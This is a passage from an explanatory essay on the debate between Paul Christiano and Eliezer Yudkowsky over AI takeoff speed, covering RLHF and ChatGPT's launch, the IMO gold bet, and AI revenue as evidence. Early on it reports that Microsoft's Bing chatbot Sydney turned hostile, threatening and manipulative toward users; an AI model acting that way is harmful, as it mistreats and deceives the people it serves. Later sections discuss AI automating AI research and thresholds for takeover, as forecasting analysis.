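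Christiano also argued that somebody would have used RLHF anyway. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought Schulman would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued hard enough that it sped up commercial AI. The only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and much of its staff came from OpenAI.

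In February 2023, Microsoft accidentally ran something like a test of how much RLHF mattered when it added a chatbot to Bing. Users soon found that the bot, code-named Sydney, could turn hostile, threatening and manipulative. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Evan Hubinger (2023) judged the examples he collected worse than anything users had tricked ChatGPT into producing, and was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning seemed. Habryka thought Microsoft had trained Sydney for a few months with the best method available other than RLHF. He called the result economically unviable and concluded that RLHF had mattered a lot.

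That reading depends on how Microsoft trained Sydney, which outsiders could only guess at. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* (2023) recounts that Microsoft wouldn't identify the model at launch and said only that it was more advanced than the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT. The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. Sydney tended to repeat itself, as untuned models do. Microsoft had had little time since ChatGPT's release to build an RLHF system, and its long description of Sydney's safety training didn't mention one.

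Gwern was right about GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed in March. The claim about RLHF is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot without more training, which fits the theory. The New Yorker later described hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4 and called the method RLHF, but Gwern suspects they did this after the launch.

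Even if Gwern was right on both counts, Sydney is a poor test of RLHF. It differed from ChatGPT in its underlying model, the quality of its training data and its access to live web search, which let it read what people were writing about it. One commenter argued that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA of early 2022, which also had no RLHF, did not. Habryka was sceptical and suggested a bet. He expected that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, Sydney would keep failing far more badly than ChatGPT did.

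Sydney did expose a gap in Christiano's evidence. He had called the effect of RLHF modest after seeing comparisons of the two text-davinci models on similar tasks. Another commenter objected that scores on ordinary tasks measure average performance, while a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst thing it will do when thousands of people are provoking it. Suppose one chatbot goes badly wrong in one conversation out of 1,000 and another in one out of 100,000. Their scores on a test of ordinary conversations would differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, but with 13 million conversations a day, the first would go badly wrong 13,000 times daily and the second 130 times. RLHF could therefore have improved the typical answer only a little and still have determined whether OpenAI was willing to release ChatGPT to the public.

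Microsoft kept Sydney on the market with a much cruder fix. Jacob Roach of the website Digital Trends reported that soon after the launch, Microsoft capped the number of replies in a session, then slowly relaxed the cap as it refined the model. An executive on the Bing team said that most conversations lasted only one to three turns and that the problems arose in long ones. So "economically unviable" was too strong, although a chatbot that has to stop after a few replies lacks much of what people liked about ChatGPT.

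## What ChatGPT does and does not show about takeoff

Fourteen months before ChatGPT came out, Yudkowsky wrote a reply to *Takeoff speeds* that applies well to ChatGPT, whose popularity jumped while its model changed only a little. He didn't deny that weaker systems come before stronger ones, but he objected that people can always find some continuous step in hindsight, and that this step often has little to do with what matters. Physicists had an almost critical nuclear pile only an hour before they had a critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80 percent slower. Yudkowsky expected people to one day point to GPT-3 as a forerunner, but he wrote that it still wasn't transforming society because it wasn't over the threshold for doing so.

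He thought the essay kept relying on the intuition that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact. He knew of many counterexamples and couldn't think of a clear case where it was true. No earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

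ChatGPT belongs on that list if impact means users. It had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and the models on the API had far less than a tenth of that following among the public. That fits Yudkowsky's view, but ChatGPT's capabilities fit Christiano's, since OpenAI released a close relative, text-davinci-003, within days of it. ChatGPT also didn't cross Yudkowsky's threshold, which was AI that transforms society, because it had no visible effect on world output.

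Whether this counts against Christiano's view depends on how we measure usefulness. He had told Yudkowsky that usefulness would rise smoothly, in steps whose size depended on when companies released things. He mostly measured it in money, and said he would be surprised if a given amount of research spending produced something worth far more than it cost. ChatGPT was free at launch, so its many users didn't bring a matching jump in revenue. But if we also count the value of free use, usefulness to the general public rose very abruptly.

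Christiano's best reply is like the one he gave about chimpanzees. Few developers had been trying to build a chat assistant for everybody, so his theory allows a jump there. He doesn't seem to have said this about ChatGPT, but he said something similar about Go. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, he attributed the leap made by DeepMind's AlphaGo to a large lab entering a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. Six days later, in a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he added that heavy investment in software generally was no reason to expect slow progress at Go.

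If jumps can happen wherever nobody has been trying, as this reply implies, a forecast of smooth takeoff also has to assume that people won't neglect anything important on the way to powerful AI. Christiano did claim this, predicting enormous spending on all the relevant technologies. Yudkowsky doubted it, because inventors often make their advances in areas with too little investment for a rival to be close behind. ChatGPT gives his doubt some support. Language models were not an obscure field by 2022, and a chat page was cheap to build, yet OpenAI and its customers left the opportunity alone for months. The neglect ended quickly once ChatGPT succeeded, so it would be harder to repeat with chatbots, but that gives little reason to expect that people won't overlook something else.

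### AI that improves AI

The larger dispute is about what happens when AI does AI research. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought the slow-takeoff side had largely won the debate. Another replied that the other side had expected abrupt change only once AI became good enough to do this research and improve itself. This second commenter called the smooth progress so far a mild surprise, but said most of the old argument had been about other questions. They offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would fail, because developers were scaling up models much faster than AI was producing economic value.

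The first commenter answered that AI was already doing some AI research, such as generating data to train other models. He or she saw no reason to expect a sudden change between automating 99.99 percent of the work and automating all of it. Others thought that AI's contribution was still too small to be evidence of how sharply progress would speed up.

The sceptics are right, at least about ChatGPT. People did nearly all the research that led from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, so we can't infer from the pace of those years how fast AI would improve if it did the research itself. Yudkowsky argued that this kind of feedback can turn a tiny difference into a huge one, as it does in a nuclear reactor. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, and grows about 22,000-fold if each is 1.001 times the size.

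Christiano also expects feedback, but expects it to build up gradually. In his picture, AI first doubles the speed of the whole field, doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. He asked Yudkowsky why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when its doubling time was about a year. Even this gradual process would be fast. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each one after it takes half as long as the last, they take less than two years in total, however many there are. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but most of the change would come in the second year.

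He made an exception for the case where people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research for a while and then become willing. He thought a hard takeoff (a very abrupt one) was very likely in that case. That would be an overhang like the one before ChatGPT, but with far more at stake.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted a disagreement they could test before the end of the world. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

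Yudkowsky won, as Christiano later confirmed. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as stressing that the method was not specific to the task. However, according to *hurtling through 2026*, the models that won gold that year all failed problem 6.

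Christiano had written down in advance how losing would change his forecasts. He would raise the probability he gave to a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent, and to transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent. He would change his mind somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also suggested that someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability. But Christiano agreed that a smaller change would be reasonable, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

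The bet was also a poor test of continuity, as he said at the time, because nobody had spent much on automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The same defence would excuse ChatGPT, but here he made it three years before the result, so it deserves more credit than one made afterwards. Shortly before the 2025 contest, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. His main worry had been that a traditional theorem prover would get a lucky set of problems. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics.

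A result can surprise forecasters and still fit an existing trend. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that could do 20-minute tasks with 80 percent success. It allows for nine months of further progress, including six for the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, and assumes that task length doubles every three months. Three doublings give 160 minutes, more than the 90 minutes IMO contestants have per problem.

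But the author wrote this after the result, and the answer depends heavily on the doubling time. A doubling every four months gives 95 minutes, which only just passes. A doubling roughly every six months, the average pace between GPT-3 and GPT-5, gives less than an hour. The gold medal therefore fits a trend that had already steepened, but it would have looked early on the older trend.

### Revenue as evidence

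Christiano had proposed a broader test in 2023, based on how much money general AI systems earn each year before growth becomes explosive. On his view, their revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars. He guessed that a believer in fast takeoff should expect a figure between $10 million and $10 trillion, with equal probability for each of the six factors of ten in that range. AI revenue of about $1 billion in 2023 had passed two of the six. This ruled out a third of the probability in the fast-takeoff forecast, which shifts the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. Reaching $100 billion would rule out two thirds and make the factor 3.

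Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objected that he had never made that forecast. He said that a belief in fast takeoff doesn't predict the revenue of today's AI, just as the conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. He added that translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, so it had long been obvious that AI could earn more than $1 billion a year. If the range starts at $1 billion, reaching $100 billion rules out half of it and the factor is only 2. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must at least believe that earlier AI won't transform the world, and that growing revenue must at some point count against that belief.

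Revenue has since passed $100 billion, but the argument continues. A 2026 LessWrong post pointed out that very capable models were cheap and available to anyone, yet society looked much the same, and called this a win for Yudkowsky over Christiano. Its author thought that if people had been told in 2021 that Yudkowsky would win the Olympiad bet and that such models would be on sale to the public, most would have expected the economic question to be settled by 2026.

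A commenter replied that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4 percent of US GDP, or roughly $120 billion a year, and had been tripling annually. Christiano seemed to have expected revenue of more than $10 trillion before AI could easily take over the world. The commenter thought that was now unlikely but expected more than $1 trillion, which is closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's on a logarithmic scale.

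Nobody can really measure that second distance, because Yudkowsky gave no figure. He had said in 2021 that he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation in OpenAI's coding model Codex or a massive leap. Christiano did give a figure, and in 2023 he expected AI revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not faster. Revenue did much better than that. Revenue on this scale is decent evidence for his claim that AI earns serious money well before it transforms the world, but we can infer little from it about whether trillions will follow in time.

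### The four-year test when time is short

Rapid growth in revenue can also count against a slow takeoff. In a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano considered a simple economy in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI produced almost nothing and the total was about 1. Output therefore roughly doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and any growth in human output takes the four-year increase past a doubling.

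The same arithmetic gives different results at other rates. The table leaves out human growth, which would add about 12 percent over four years.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% of human output | 185% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A slow takeoff needs at least 100 percent in the last column, so AI can grow no more than about threefold a year. Going from $1 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2026 is nearly fivefold a year. Some companies grew much faster. *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* reports that Anthropic tripled its revenue in a single quarter of 2026. By November, Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) discussed why revenue growth was slowing.

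Revenue is only a rough stand-in for output, and Christiano's comment lists several things that would slow the real economy down. People and AI produce more together than separately, new computers take time to build, and investment can't keep multiplying forever. On the other hand, AI may be used mostly for AI research, speeding up AI progress before it does much for the rest of the economy. He had raised his chance of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50, but almost all of that probability was now on cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. He put the chance of the kind of sudden leap Yudkowsky has in mind below 10 percent.

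Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, expects takeoff to be fast by Christiano's definition. He argues that once superintelligence exists, world output will double in a year or less. Weaker systems can double it first only if they spread through the economy and stay in use for years, and they won't have time if superintelligence is only a few years away. Revenue figures support his argument. AI revenue is about a tenth of a percent of world output, so even if it tripled every year, it would take about six years to match what people produce.

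No four-year doubling had seemed to be on its way, which Christiano mostly took as a sign that powerful AI was more than ten years off, while Kokotajlo took it as a sign that takeoff would be fast. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano agreed that a fast takeoff was probable if such AI arrived within ten years.

Christiano now thinks it could arrive much sooner. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he called his forecast extremely uncertain but said that full automation of AI research might be anywhere from several months to several years away. Six months after that, he said, AI could have made more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the transformer. In November he told Patel there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down.

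If that happened and world output soon afterwards doubled within a single year, takeoff would be fast by his four-year test, because no four-year doubling would have come first. The models could still have improved without any large jump. Christiano also said there was very little chance of making the transition in a way that looks smooth (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He seems to have meant that it would be disorderly, which is compatible with steady progress if that progress is fast enough.
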